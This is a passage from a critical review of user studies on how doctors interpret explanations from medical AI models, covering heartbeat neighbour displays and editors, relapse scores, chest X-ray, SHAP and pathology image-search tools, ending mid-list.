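Suresh and colleagues worked out four operations for editing the trace with a cardiologist. Amplify makes the trace taller, dampen makes it flatter, stretch widens it and compress narrows it. The doctor can apply each one to the whole trace or to a selected part. The program then runs the edited beat through the network and adds a row showing the new trace, its 50 neighbours and their classes. Lines connect the neighbours that appear in both rows, so few lines mean that the edit has moved the beat into a very different group.

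Suresh and colleagues built a drawing program on the same principle. When they erased the inner rings from a sketch of an onion, nearly all its neighbours were blueberries. Because the edit changed only one recognisable feature, the result suggests that the model associates inner rings with onions.

Edits to a heartbeat seldom change only one feature. In one example from Suresh and colleagues, the model classifies a narrow beat as supraventricular. A doctor might suspect that the model is relying on the narrowness, and predict that stretching the beat will shift the output towards normal. It does, and Suresh and colleagues conclude that the suspicion was right and that the model's behaviour makes clinical sense. The second conclusion is doubtful because supraventricular beats usually have a QRS complex of near-normal width. Width therefore separates the two classes poorly, and a wider complex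 should, if anything, look more ventricular. Stretching the whole trace also broadens the T-wave and delays the next beat, and either change could have affected the output. A doctor would need to stretch the QRS complex alone to test whether the model relies on its width.

The doctor can also use the editor for a rougher test that needs no hypothesis. The doctor makes several small changes that should not affect the diagnosis, and becomes more cautious if the prediction flips. A flip is a good reason for doubt, but a steady prediction is weaker evidence that the network is right. Most training beats were normal, and a network biased towards "normal" can keep predicting it through many small edits and still be wrong.

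Any editor can also produce inputs that would never occur in a patient. Suresh and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing operations that match how doctors think about a trace, but a doctor can still stretch one part of a beat until it looks like nothing a heart would produce. The network will still return 50 neighbours and a class, and the doctor may learn little from them about how it handles real beats.

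### How the sessions ran

The paper's abstract describes the participants as 14 physicians, but 11 were physicians and three were fourth-year medical students. Suresh and colleagues do not give the physicians' specialties. In an earlier version of the paper, they justified the task by saying that most physicians are familiar with reading ECG beats. That is probably true, but a cardiologist and a dermatologist would differ greatly in their skill at reading a fusion beat.

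Each participant used all three tools over a video call. The highlights and the neighbours came first, in random order, and the neighbours with the editor came last. The researchers briefly demonstrated each tool before participants used it. They asked participants to imagine that their workplace had adopted the tool, and told them that the model performed well overall. They also presented each screen as the output of a different model, so that opinions of one would be less likely to carry over to the next. After each set of beats, they asked what the participant thought the model could and could not do.

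Each condition contained 12 beats, three from each class, so fusion beats made up a quarter of the test despite being less than 1% of the data. Suresh and colleagues chose the four wrong predictions in each set to match the model's real weaknesses, so none of them involved a normal beat. The doctors had just heard that the model performed well, but in each condition it was wrong on four of the nine abnormal beats, the cases where help would be most valuable.

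The sessions lasted 52 minutes on average and covered 36 beats, which leaves less than a minute and a half per beat, even before subtracting the demonstrations and interviews. That is enough for a first reaction and some exploration, but probably not enough to become fluent with an unfamiliar display.

### What else differed between the screens

Randomising the order of the first two conditions was sensible, because participants might improve with practice or tire during the session. But the editor always came after them, when participants had already judged 24 beats, 12 of them with the neighbour display. Practice could therefore explain any improvement with the editor, and tiredness could have hidden a benefit if there was no improvement. This weakens any comparison of scores with and without the editor. It matters less for the observations of what doctors tried to do with the editor, since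 those do not depend on a comparison.

The beats may also have differed in difficulty from screen to screen. Suresh and colleagues describe 12 beats loaded into each condition, which suggests that each screen had its own fixed set. If the beats on the highlight screen were harder, the highlights would look worse than they were. Rotating the sets among the screens would have controlled for this.

A more serious problem is that the screens used different rules to make predictions. On the highlight screen, the prediction was the class to which the network gave the highest probability. On the neighbour screens, it was the most common class among the 50 neighbours, as Suresh (2023) states explicitly in her doctoral dissertation, *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*. The two rules can give different results because the network's output layer gives each of the 32 numbers its own weight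 for each class, whereas the distance formula weights them all equally. The prediction for the same beat could therefore be wrong on one type of screen and correct on the other.

The errors may also have looked more certain on the highlight screen than on the histogram of neighbours. A network can assign a probability of 95% to a wrong answer, and the highlight screen would then show the doctor that answer with high confidence. When the neighbours are wrong, the histogram might show a split of 26 to 24, which would warn the doctor. Participants accepted fewer wrong predictions when they had the neighbours, but some of that improvement could have come from errors that were easier to doubt. Suresh and colleagues do not report how confident the wrong predictions were on each screen.

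The study also cannot separate the effect of the histogram from that of the traces. The highlight screen gave one probability for the winning class, while the neighbour screen showed how the vote was divided among all the classes and also let doctors inspect the beats. Perhaps the division of the vote was enough to make them careful. A fourth screen with the histogram and no traces would have tested this easily, and the result would matter to a hospital because a bar chart is much quicker to read than 50 traces.

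The last weakness is that participants saw each beat alone. Several said they would normally read a strip of beats from several leads, often over a grid for measuring distances, and some were less sure of their answers without that context. The cardiologists who labelled the data had seen the surrounding beats, so some labels were based on evidence that neither the model nor the participants had. Suresh and colleagues argue that this limitation applied equally to every screen, so comparisons between the screens still hold.

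The reply is fair but incomplete, because the missing context may not have affected every screen equally. Doctors who cannot see the rhythm have to rely on shape, and the neighbour display gave them 50 more shapes to study while the highlights gave them none. With a full strip, they could have identified many early beats from the timing alone. They would then have needed both explanations less, and the neighbours' advantage over the highlights might well have been smaller.

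## Linking an explanation to clinical concepts

Suresh and colleagues expected past heartbeats to help doctors more than highlights would. They drew on the idea from psychology that people think about a problem in familiar units, or "chunks". For a heartbeat, a chunk might be a broad QRS complex or a missing P-wave. A doctor can compare an explanation in these units directly with her own reading of the trace, whereas she would first have to translate a score for each point.

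The researchers call this problem the "gulf of evaluation", a term from a 1985 paper on computer interfaces by Hutchins, Hollan and Norman. It means the gap between what a screen shows and how the user understands the subject. Highlights leave this gap wide because they mark part of the trace without naming the property that mattered.

The studies offer fair evidence that linking an explanation to clinical concepts makes it easier for doctors to use. They offer much less evidence that it gives doctors a more accurate picture of the model, and some of their evidence suggests the opposite.

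### What doctors saw in the neighbours

Ten of the 14 participants in the heartbeat study used clinical concepts to reason about the model when they looked at neighbours. They mentioned a depression in the signal, the presence of a T-wave, and the P-R interval, which is the time from the start of the P-wave to the start of the QRS complex. One participant agreed with a ventricular prediction because the QRS complex should be broad in such a beat and was broad in all the similar examples.

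Another beat had neighbours split between normal and supraventricular. The normal ones seemed to have a P-wave and the supraventricular ones did not, so the participant concluded that the model could not detect whether the new beat had one. A doctor can then look for a P-wave on the trace. Eight participants interpreted the model's uncertainty in a similar way. One of them correctly called the new beat supraventricular on the grounds that it lacked a P-wave, even though most of its neighbours were normal.

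The same people struggled to interpret the highlights. One asked, "Is it looking at the height of this, is it looking at width?" and many others had similar trouble. Another participant found that the model sometimes highlighted parts they would also have considered, but still thought the prediction was wrong.

The neighbours did not help when they looked so different from what participants expected that participants could not say why the model had grouped them together. But the clear contrast with the highlights is the best evidence in these studies that the form of an explanation affects how doctors reason with it.

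It is weaker evidence that the doctors understood the model, because they picked out the shared features by eye and the network may have relied on others. Any P-wave they could see probably belonged to the next beat.

One participant's use of the input editor raises a similar doubt. The model had classified a beat as ventricular, and the participant thought it looked "a little narrow, which is partly what ventricular means". This is backwards, since ventricular beats are typically wide. The participant predicted that stretching the beat would make it normal. Most of the new neighbours were more normal, and the participant became more confident that the original beat was ventricular. Suresh and colleagues present this as a successful check of the model's reasoning. However, the participant predicted the model's behaviour correctly for the wrong medical reason, and the editor did not reveal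 the error.

### Ten oncologists and a relapse score

Past cases did far worse in the lung cancer study. The study was part of CLARIFY, an EU-funded project in which 12 institutions in five countries worked to help oncologists adjust treatment and decide when patients should return for follow-up. The team selected 1,348 patients with early-stage non-small-cell lung cancer from the records of 15,337 cancer patients. The records covered diagnosis, symptoms, other illnesses, smoking and treatment.

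The team turned these records into a knowledge graph, a network in which patients and facts about them, such as a tumour stage or a symptom, are points joined by labelled links. A model then learns a list of numbers for each point and uses the lists to estimate how plausible a missing link is, in this case the link between a patient and relapse. The model was right for 68% of 200 patients whose data were not used in training. Anjara and colleagues do not report how many of these patients relapsed, so it is hard to tell how much better 68% is than guessing.

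Janik and Costabello, who co-wrote the paper, had built a new explanation method for the project. It samples past patients, picks out suitable examples, combines them into a typical case and turns the result into a small graph. The mock-up screen showed the oncologists their own patient's attributes beside those of two or three "influential" past patients.

The first patient was straightforward, with a relapse score of 61%, and the second was more complicated. Seven of the ten oncologists said the examples confused or misled them, and only three understood the approach. Five felt overwhelmed, four found the system useful, and four said something was missing. Six could not see it fitting into their working day, although four of those six would use it with changes.

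Most of the oncologists were answering in a second language, which may have added to the confusion. Language is unlikely to explain all of it, because two participants recalled that the score had been clear before the examples appeared.

Anjara and colleagues grouped the oncologists' comments into five themes. One was the "concept/execution gap": the oncologists liked the idea of a relapse predictor, which they did not have for lung cancer, but doubted that this version could do the job.

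"Manifestation of process" refers to the extent to which users could see that the model had done any analysis. Some oncologists thought the score was based only on the patients shown, although it was based on more than 1,000, as stated on the screen. One asked whether the comparison was with "the 2 other patients here or a bigger group". Another saw only a table of facts that she had entered into the records herself, and wanted to know which of those facts made the patient high-risk.

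The researchers used "perception of credibility" for reactions to whether the output was believable. One oncologist thought 61% was not enough without further information, and some found it reassuring to see patient data behind the score. But in the complicated case, one oncologist rejected the comparison outright because the influential patient had received a different type of surgery and treatment. "Perception of utility" covered the complaint that the display did not help anyone choose a treatment. One participant thought it would suit research better than daily work.

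The last theme was "frozen vs. dynamic". The oncologists saw a fixed score but wanted a calculator that would let them enter a patient's age, tumour and stage and see how the risk of relapse would change with different treatments. One pointed to an existing breast cancer predictor that works like this.

Anjara and colleagues suggest adding such what-if analyses, but these would require a model of the causal effects of treatments, not just a better display of the current model. Oncologists tend to give chemotherapy to patients they consider more likely to relapse, so a model trained on past records may associate the treatment with a higher risk even if the drug lowers it. An oncologist who switched "chemotherapy" on and saw the score rise could draw the dangerous conclusion that the treatment increases the risk.

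### Medical words are not always clinical concepts

Using medical terms may not be enough to make an explanation useful to doctors. For the lung cancer display, the developers had drawn up the list of features with two oncologists at the hospital, over several meetings and by email. Yet one participant explained why the terms were no use. "Cardiopathy" could mean serious heart disease or a well-controlled arrhythmia with no consequences. High blood pressure might be mild or very hard to control. "Smoker" didn't specify how much the patient smoked.

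Doctors use all the terms in the table, but an oncologist thinking about relapse needs something more specific, such as whether the patient's heart disease limits the choice of treatment. The table also did not rank the attributes by importance, so one that might matter a great deal looked the same as one that hardly mattered. A P-wave, by contrast, bears directly on the class of a heartbeat.

Anjara and colleagues hypothesized that clinicians would judge the system by how well the variables it used matched the features they considered important. The complaints fit this hypothesis but do not test it, because the researchers did not measure the match or compare displays with different degrees of it. The complaints could also mean that doctors want to see a model follow their own rules of thumb, in which case a good match might mainly feed confirmation bias.

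Two of the three institutions behind the paper are Dublin units of the consulting firm Accenture, and the third is the Madrid hospital where the oncologists worked. The corporate affiliation makes the criticism of the explanation method more believable, since the team was reporting the failure of its own product. The paper's praise for think-aloud sessions calls for more caution. The team says the sessions taught it more than months of gathering requirements from clinicians, but it was assessing its own project, and there is nothing to compare that assessment against.

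### Why similar cases helped in one study and confused in the other

Both studies explained a prediction by showing past cases, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Heartbeats (2022) | Lung cancer relapse (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a past case | A waveform | A set of attributes in a table |
| Number of cases | 50 | Two or three |
| Task | Classify a pattern on the screen | Forecast an outcome |
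| Part the cases played | Their majority class was the prediction | They explained a prediction already made |
| Control over the display | Doctors chose which cases to compare | None |
| Accuracy of the model | 98.3% | 68% |

The form of an explanation probably matters a good deal. A doctor can compare overlaid waveforms at a glance, but has to go through a table one attribute at a time and remember the differences.

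The number of cases may also matter because fifty neighbours show both a common pattern and the variation around it, whereas two or three patients look like a very small study. Oncologists, who are used to evidence from large groups, objected to relying on so few patients. One said that what mattered was the conclusion from the overall population, "not just two".

Doctors can also check a neighbour's label more easily in the heartbeat task than in the relapse task. The evidence for a heartbeat's class is mostly in its shape, so a doctor can look at a neighbour and judge whether its label makes sense. A list of a patient's attributes doesn't show whether the patient will relapse, and even an oncologist who agrees that two patients are alike has little reason to expect the same outcome, particularly if their treatments differed.

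The role of the cases may best explain the mistake about the score. In the heartbeat study, a doctor who thought the prediction came from the cases on the screen was right, because it was a vote among those 50 beats. An oncologist could naturally read the relapse screen the same way, but the score there did not come from the cases shown.

No study separates these factors. Researchers could test them by showing doctors three heartbeats instead of 50, or by showing oncologists a plot of outcomes for 50 similar patients. Until then, the two studies can't support a general conclusion for or against example-based explanations.

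### Chest X-rays and a convincing misunderstanding

An earlier project, *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020), combined visible patterns with a few comparison cases on a screen designed for doctors who order chest X-rays and have to make sense of the results. Its model, CheXpert, was a neural network developed with 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. It labels a single X-ray with findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

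The team surveyed 39 referring physicians and 38 radiologists, designed a prototype with three physicians, and then had six people, two of them medical students, think aloud while using a working version. The screen arranged information in the three layers that radiologists use: the examination (which part of the image to look at), the observation (what is visible there) and the impression (the possible diagnosis). A doctor could click on "pneumonia" and trace it back to an observation and then to a region of the image.

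During the design work, the researchers noticed that physicians who knew more radiology tended to start with the image and work up to the diagnosis, while those who knew less radiology often started with the diagnosis. A unit of explanation that suits a radiologist may therefore be the wrong place for a paediatrician to start.

The six participants rated image comparisons as the most helpful features. They could set a region beside a normal and an abnormal example, or look at the same patient's earlier X-rays. This suggests that a few past cases can be enough when doctors can see the resemblance, though only six people gave their opinion.

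The participants' understanding of the model is more doubtful. Before using the full screen, five of the six could not say how the AI had reached its results. Afterwards, all six said that it had compared the X-ray with normal and abnormal images and with earlier ones. Xie and colleagues count this as an improvement because it reflects how the network learned from examples. But the network analyses each image on its own, without comparing it with others. Two participants said they thought it had also analysed the patient's earlier X-rays.

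The oncologists made a similar mistake in 2023. In both studies, people assumed that what they saw on the screen was what the model had used. The X-ray screen was highly visual, so tables cannot be the only cause of this mistake.

Xie and colleagues use "explanation" for information about how the system got from an image to a result, and "justification" for outside information that supports the result, such as the patient's history or how common the disease is. All the image comparisons count as justification, so the features that doctors liked best were about whether the answer was plausible and had little to do with how the model had produced it.

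The researchers recommend more justification for referring physicians and more explanation for radiologists, which is a reasonable guide to what each group wants. But good justification can make a model look sound when it reached the right answer for a bad reason and will fail on the next patient. The study could not test for this because much of the explanatory content was added by hand, using clinical reports and a radiologist's input.

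### Scores for parts that doctors already use

A later interview study suggests that the problem in the heartbeat study was what feature attribution was scoring, rather than feature attribution in general. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German heart specialists, including two nurses, about a prototype that warns of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. The team built the model, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), from only 173 sets of laboratory results.

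Each participant looked at one patient with three kinds of explanation. Twelve of the 15 preferred a SHAP bar chart showing how much each of seven blood values had contributed to the risk. Ten said it agreed with their clinical experience. One cardiologist would have expected NT-proBNP, a substance that rises in the blood when the heart is under strain, to contribute the most, which is what the chart showed.

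So clinicians can follow an explanation of a forecast, even when the forecast is made from a table of numbers. It probably helped that each bar stood for a test result they interpret routinely, so nobody had to ask which measurement the model was using. The interviewers had also briefly explained how to read each display, and until then some participants had been unsure about the chart's labels and units.

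Agreement with experience is a limited test of an explanation. Another display gave a simple rule based on two blood values, and ten of the 15 complained that it was too simple or added little. One internist said, "I don't need the AI to restate it." Familiar concepts can reassure clinicians or seem like a waste of time, depending on the display, but either way clinicians don't learn where the model is likely to fail.

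The third display, a table of what-if scenarios, is relevant to the oncologists' wish for a calculator. It showed how the predicted risk would fall if certain blood values changed. Six participants misread the separate scenarios as measurements taken over time. Some liked exploring possible treatments, but others warned that the suggestions could mislead. A doctor cannot directly lower NT-proBNP, and one cardiologist feared that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to give an inappropriate transfusion. The variables were all clinical, but changing them in the model did not correspond to anything a doctor could sensibly do.

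*CHiRPE* (2026) compares raw scores with clinical units more directly, for a system that analyses clinical text. Five clinicians rated how well different presentations of SHAP scores fitted the way they would understand symptoms. On a seven-point scale, plots of scores for single words averaged 2.0, bars that grouped the scores by symptom averaged 4.2, and a graph with a written narrative averaged 6.0. Grouping the scores by symptom and putting them into prose both seem to have helped. The sizes of these gains are very uncertain because there were only five raters and they were judging the developers' own formats.

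### A language model that writes the clinical report

Language models can now do the grouping and write the prose. Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight*, applied one to a system that screens people for cognitive impairment from up to 30 seconds of speech. The screening model classifies speakers as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. It combines analyses of the transcript and the sound with the speaker's age, and is correct for about 72% of people.

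The explanation begins with SHAP scores for the words in the transcript. A language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, then works in four stages:

1. It assigns the high-scoring words to six areas, including richness of vocabulary, sentence complexity and coherence.
2. It interprets separate measurements of the person's language, such as how often words repeat and how long the pauses are.
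3. It compares the two interpretations and combines them.
4. It writes a short report on the four most informative areas.

In one example from a healthy speaker, SHAP highlighted "curtains" and "apron", and the report treated them as signs of a rich vocabulary. In a speaker with Alzheimer's disease, it highlighted vague expressions such as "something", and the report described difficulty finding words. An observation about vocabulary is more useful to a doctor than a highlighted word alone.

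Two primary care physicians checked 70 of these reports without seeing the model's predictions or the diagnoses. They agreed in 98% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 87%. If the physicians either accepted or rejected each report, both must have given the same verdict to more than nine reports in ten. The result therefore depends on the very few reports that either of them judged differently from the rest.

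Three other primary care physicians and two neurologists then thought aloud while using the system. Haghbin and colleagues report that these physicians said the summaries gave them evidence they could act on, and that the sessions confirmed a strong potential for use in clinical work. The system scored 82 out of 100 on a standard ease-of-use questionnaire. The paper presents these findings in a few favourable sentences, without quotations or themes, and describes no case in which a physician hesitated, misread a report or disagreed with one. The sessions show that five physicians received the system well, but almost nothing about how physicians reason with such reports.

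The reports also leave out much of what the model uses, because the SHAP scores cover only the words and not the sound of the voice. Zolnoori, Azadmaleki and colleagues (2025), in *National Institute on Aging PREPARE Challenge*, had tested the parts of the same screening model separately. The voice alone was about as informative as the transcript alone, with F1 scores (a measure of classification performance) of 68.2% and 68.9%. Haghbin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to extend the method to sound.

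They do not discuss a further problem. The second-stage measurements describe the person's speech, but the screening model never received them as inputs. When the language model blends them with the SHAP scores, a physician reading the report cannot tell which statements concern the model and which concern the patient. In Xie and colleagues' terms, the report mixes explanation with justification and presents both in the same confident prose. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), which tested concept-based explanations of retinal images, warns against treating an explanation as reliable just because people can understand it.

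The language model receives the prediction at every stage, so if the prediction is wrong, it might well find words in the transcript to support it and write a report that reads just as well. The physicians' check could not expose this weakness, because all 70 reports came from people whom the classifier had labeled correctly.

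## Recognising what a model cannot do

A doctor who can connect a prediction to a P-wave or a broad QRS complex still needs to know when the prediction is likely to be wrong, and why. The reason matters because it determines what she should do next. The heartbeat study contains examples of four limits, although Suresh and colleagues do not set them out as a list:

| Limit | Heartbeat example | What the doctor might see | Sensible response |
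|---|---|---|---|
| A truly ambiguous case | A fusion beat, which is part normal and part ventricular | Neighbours from both classes that all resemble the beat | Order another test or ask a colleague |
| Too few training cases of a kind | A supraventricular beat, from a class that makes up 2.7% of the data | Neighbours that look unlike the beat, or come mostly from a commoner class | Rely more on one's own reading of such beats |
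| Labels set with information the model never saw | Two beats with nearly the same shape, one of which came early | Near-identical traces with different labels | Look at the surrounding beats |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant changes | A beat that switches from supraventricular to normal after a slight edit | A new class after a change that should not matter | Give this prediction less weight |

On the screen, an ambiguous beat can look like one whose label depends on information that isn't shown, because both have similar-looking neighbours from different classes. For example, a beat that the cardiologists called supraventricular because it came early is ambiguous only to someone who can't see the beats around it. Collecting more single beats would not solve either problem, but it would help with a rare class.

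### Doubt when the neighbours disagreed

All 14 participants said they gave a prediction less weight when the overlaid traces varied a lot, and they felt more confident in their answers when the traces were consistent. Some could tell harmless variation from a warning sign. One physician thought it made sense for a beat that wasn't "picture perfect" to have varied neighbours, but said of another result, "I wouldn't just listen to the machine".

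Eight participants attributed the model's uncertainty to a real difficulty in reading the beat. One was unsurprised that a fusion beat had ventricular neighbours, since a fusion beat is partly ventricular. Another could not decide between supraventricular and ventricular, and was reassured that the neighbours were split in the same way. This physician would have done further tests in person, which is a good response to an ambiguous beat. The reassurance is harder to justify, because the hesitation and the split may have had different causes. For instance, the physician may have found the shape unclear, while the neighbours were mixed because the training data held few supraventricular beats.

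Variation among the neighbours is also an imperfect warning, because all fifty can agree on a wrong answer. Suresh and colleagues do not report how often that happened. Participants seldom used the input editor when the neighbours were consistent, because they saw no need to check the model's reasoning. They would therefore have been least likely to examine an error when the neighbours agreed.

Some participants also questioned the labels. One physician thought that several "normal" neighbours could be abnormal and wanted to know what the labels were based on. A medical student was puzzled by neighbours labelled ventricular that looked normal. The student guessed that the annotators had probably been right but that "it's not using all that information here". The student was correct, and no other participant in the paper describes a limit of the model as precisely. The neighbour display made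 this possible because it showed past labels, which the highlight screen did not.

### The data gap that nobody suspected

When the neighbours were poor matches, it did not occur to any participant that the training data might hold too few beats of that kind. Suresh and colleagues had wanted to see whether their tools would reveal this imbalance, but the tools did not.

The imbalance has a large effect on a vote among neighbours. Normal beats outnumber supraventricular ones by about 33 to 1 in this dataset. Suppose that a particular shape is ten times as common among supraventricular beats as among normal ones. The ratio of normal to supraventricular beats with that shape is still

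89.3 / (2.7 × 10) ≈ 3.3.

A typical set of 50 neighbours would then contain about 38 normal beats and 12 supraventricular ones, so the model would predict "normal" even though the beat's shape strongly suggests a supraventricular one.

The vote accurately describes the database, where most beats of that shape are normal. But it could mislead a doctor whose patient is known to have frequent supraventricular beats, and it was a poor guide in the study, where each screen held three beats from each class. A doctor who doesn't know about the imbalance in the database, and so can't allow for it, is likely to read 38 out of 50 as a judgement about the shape. The physician who called a beat supraventricular because it lacked a P-wave, despite a majority vote for normal, may have been correcting for the imbalance without knowing it.

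The class totals also overstate how varied the data are. The training set contained roughly 2,200 supraventricular beats, but Suresh and colleagues believe it had too few similar ones to fill a screen of 50. The likely reason is that the class covers several kinds of early beat and all the recordings come from only 47 people. Some kinds may have come from one or two patients.

The participants had little chance of working this out, because the screen did not show how many beats of each class were in the training data and the researchers had told them that the model performed well overall. When the researchers explained the problem after the sessions, the participants understood how it would affect the neighbours. A few sentences at the start might have been enough to make them aware of the problem, though remembering to apply an explanation to an odd-looking beat is harder than understanding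 it.

### What doctors and students did with the editor

Ten participants used the editor to test a specific idea about the model. They predicted how an edit would change the neighbours, made the edit, and became more confident in the model's reasoning if they were right. One physician concluded from several edits that the narrowness of a beat had a large effect on the output. The editor is well suited to supporting this modest claim about the model.

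Six participants made several small changes to a beat to see whether the prediction held. One medical student saw the prediction switch quickly from supraventricular to normal and began to doubt that the model could tell those classes apart. The doubt was justified, since the model missed about three in ten supraventricular test beats. Another student was reassured when the prediction for a normal beat stayed normal through a series of edits, but this stability is much weaker evidence when the network was trained mostly on normal beats.

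Five participants got results they could not explain. Typically they made a change that should have pushed the beat towards an abnormal class, but the neighbours became more normal instead. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to the same shortage of abnormal beats, which left the network with a coarser representation of those classes. The participants appropriately relied less on the model in these cases, but they did not learn what was wrong. A doctor who knew the cause could be more careful with every beat of the same kind, instead of distrusting only the one prediction that looked strange.

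Suresh and colleagues list most of their findings by participant, so it is possible to compare the 11 physicians with the three fourth-year medical students:

| What participants did | Physicians (of 11) | Students (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Used clinical concepts to reason about the neighbours | 8 | 2 |
| Connected the model's uncertainty to a clinical ambiguity | 8 | 0 |
| Tested a specific hypothesis with the editor | 10 | 0 |
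| Checked the effect of several small changes | 4 | 2 |
| Could not interpret some of the editor's results | 4 | 1 |

The clearest difference is in hypothesis-testing, which ten of the 14 participants did, but none of the three students. If experience made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 90. That calculation is for a contrast chosen after the results were known, and three students from the researchers' own networks can't represent medical students in general. But the students' own explanation fits the difference. They often said that they "didn't know enough" to have something to test, and that a more experienced person might.

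The students knew the relevant vocabulary, since two of them used clinical concepts when they looked at the neighbours. But to test the model, a user must also know which feature should separate two classes and which way the prediction should move when that feature changes. Making small edits is easier, but the user must still judge which changes are medically irrelevant.

Suresh and colleagues suggest narrowing down the choice of edits with automatically generated counterfactuals, which are slightly altered inputs that the model classifies differently. Doctors could then decide which of these altered beats made medical sense. This would give inexperienced users somewhere to start, but they would still have to judge what makes medical sense, which they find hardest.

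### A correct guess about the model and a mistaken premise

Experienced physicians could still run unsound tests. The physician who stretched a "little narrow" beat and saw its neighbours become more normal (P9 in Suresh and colleagues' study) assumed that narrowness is part of what makes a beat ventricular. Another physician, P13, said of a different beat that a ventricular QRS complex should be broad.

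P13 was right. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, the QRS complex of an early ventricular beat usually lasts more than 120 milliseconds. *Remote, smart telemonitoring of COVID-19 survivors for early detection of deterioration* gives 80 to 100 milliseconds as the duration of a normal complex.

StatPearls explains that a ventricular beat can be narrow when it starts in one of the fascicles, the branches of the heart's fast wiring, because it then activates both ventricles almost together. *Where is the exact origin of narrow premature ventricular contractions manifesting qR* describes patients whose ventricular beats had QRS complexes of 80 to 130 milliseconds. These beats are exceptions, and a doctor who sees a narrow complex should still normally think a ventricular origin less likely.

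P9 said "narrow" and expected that stretching the beat would make it normal, which would make little sense if P9 had meant "broad". A slip of the tongue is still possible, since people do not edit their speech when they think aloud.

P9's reasoning depended on three beliefs:

1. Ventricular beats tend to be narrow.
2. The model called this beat ventricular because it was narrow.
3. The beat really was ventricular.

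The editor could test only the belief about the model, not whether real ventricular beats are narrow. Yet the successful prediction made P9 more confident that the beat was ventricular. P9 later described this as a general habit: "If I can predict what's going to happen I'm more likely to be confident".

In this case the habit leads to the wrong conclusion. If P9 guessed correctly that the model treats narrow beats as ventricular, then the model uses width in the opposite way from a cardiologist, and a doctor should trust it less on such beats. P9 did not see this because the model appeared to rely on the same mistaken premise, and the agreement felt like confirmation.

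The guess about the model may also have been wrong, because stretching a trace changes more than the width of the QRS complex. Several other edits had pushed neighbours towards normal when doctors expected the opposite, so "it will become more normal" may have been an easy prediction to get right. Suppose, for illustration, that a model relying on narrowness would shift towards normal in 90% of such tests and any other model in 60%. Seeing the shift would then multiply the odds that the model relied on narrowness by only 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6).

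P9 would have learned more from testing a riskier prediction. If P9's account of the model was right, compressing the QRS complex of a normal beat should bring in ventricular neighbours. That change would go against the pull towards normal, so it would be harder to explain in another way. P9 could also have checked the medical premise directly by selecting the ventricular neighbours and looking at the width of their QRS complexes, as P13 did when noticing that every similar beat had a broad complex.

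Even the observation that the beat was narrow is uncertain. The network's data have one measurement every 8 milliseconds, so the gap between the top of the normal range and the 120-millisecond threshold covers only two or three measurements. Participants had no grid for measuring the beat's width, and the trace probably left out the first part of the QRS complex.

Suresh and colleagues do not say whether the beat was ventricular, so P9 may have reached the right answer. One case can't show how common the mistake is, but it reveals a weakness in using confidence as a measure of success. A tool that lets doctors confirm their guesses about a model will raise their confidence even when their medical premises are wrong.

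### Pathologists probing an image search

Three years earlier, researchers at Google had seen doctors test a model with tools designed for other purposes. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), Cai, Reif and colleagues gave pathologists a program called SMILY, which searched past cases for images that resembled a new tissue sample. SMILY used a general-purpose image network to turn each image into 128 numbers, then retrieved the past images whose numbers were closest, along with their diagnoses. It resembled the neighbour display for heartbeats, except that it made no prediction of its own.

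Pathologists could refine a search in three ways. They could crop the image to one region, mark some results as good examples, or move a slider for a clinical concept. One slider controlled "fused glands", a feature that helps to separate grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer. To build the sliders, two pathologists marked which concepts were present in 100 images. For each concept, a simple classifier then found the direction v in the 128-number space that best separated images with the concept from images without it. Moving the slider by an amount s changes the search from q to

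q′ = q + s·v,

and the program retrieves the images closest to q′.

A slider always returns real images from past patients, so it cannot produce impossible tissue the way a heartbeat editor can produce an impossible beat. It can still change more than the user intends. Cai and colleagues asked another pathologist to name the concept behind each slider from the images alone. The pathologist identified most of them, but for the fused-glands slider also named three other features, two of them biologically related to fused glands. At its highest setting, this slider sometimes returned harmless supporting tissue whose small dots looked like heavily fused glands.

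Twelve pathologists, with an average of almost ten years' experience after residency, each read six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. They used the image-search tool SMILY for three and a plain grid of similar images for the others. Unexpected results led many to form theories about the algorithm. One suspected that it "must have been picking up on some of these single nuclei". Another wanted to cut a gland out of the image to test a hypothesis. Participants tested their theories by removing whatever they thought had misled the search and running it again, and some began to crop out likely distractions in advance.

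Pathologists repeated searches partly to find out whether the mistake was theirs or the tool's. One kept seeing cases of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, a change in cells that can precede cancer, and said, "Now I'm questioning myself". The results might have been noise, or they might have pointed to something the pathologist had missed. If a result disappears when the user removes an irrelevant gland from the search, that gland probably caused it. If the result remains, the pathologist has a reason to look at the tissue again. Doctors interpreting heartbeats also had to decide whether they or the model were wrong when the two disagreed.

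Cai and colleagues did not count how many of these theories were correct or check them against the network. The refinement tools did increase pathologists' trust. On a seven-point scale, pathologists rated SMILY's capability at 6.0 and the plain grid's at 4.7, and they found SMILY's images more useful for diagnosis. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, although 72 readings were enough to detect only a large difference.

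Cai and colleagues recognised the problem seen in P9's session. They warn that users may refine a search only towards evidence for what they already believe, or think the results are improving when they are not. One pathologist using a slider asked how much of the result came from "my subjective interpretation hoping to get that response back". Cai and colleagues suggest that a system could point out refinements the user has not tried, or alert the user when evidence grows for a diagnosis they are not considering. A heartbeat editor could similarly propose an edit for which the doctor's theory and a rival theory predict different results.

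### What clinicians want to know beforehand

Probing a model case by case is a slow way to learn facts that its developers already know. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted basic facts about the model at the outset. They compared these facts with what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek, such as the colleague's standards and how well these fit their own.

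The team later listed four kinds of information in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021):

- **Capabilities and limitations:** how well the model performs overall and on cases that people find difficult.
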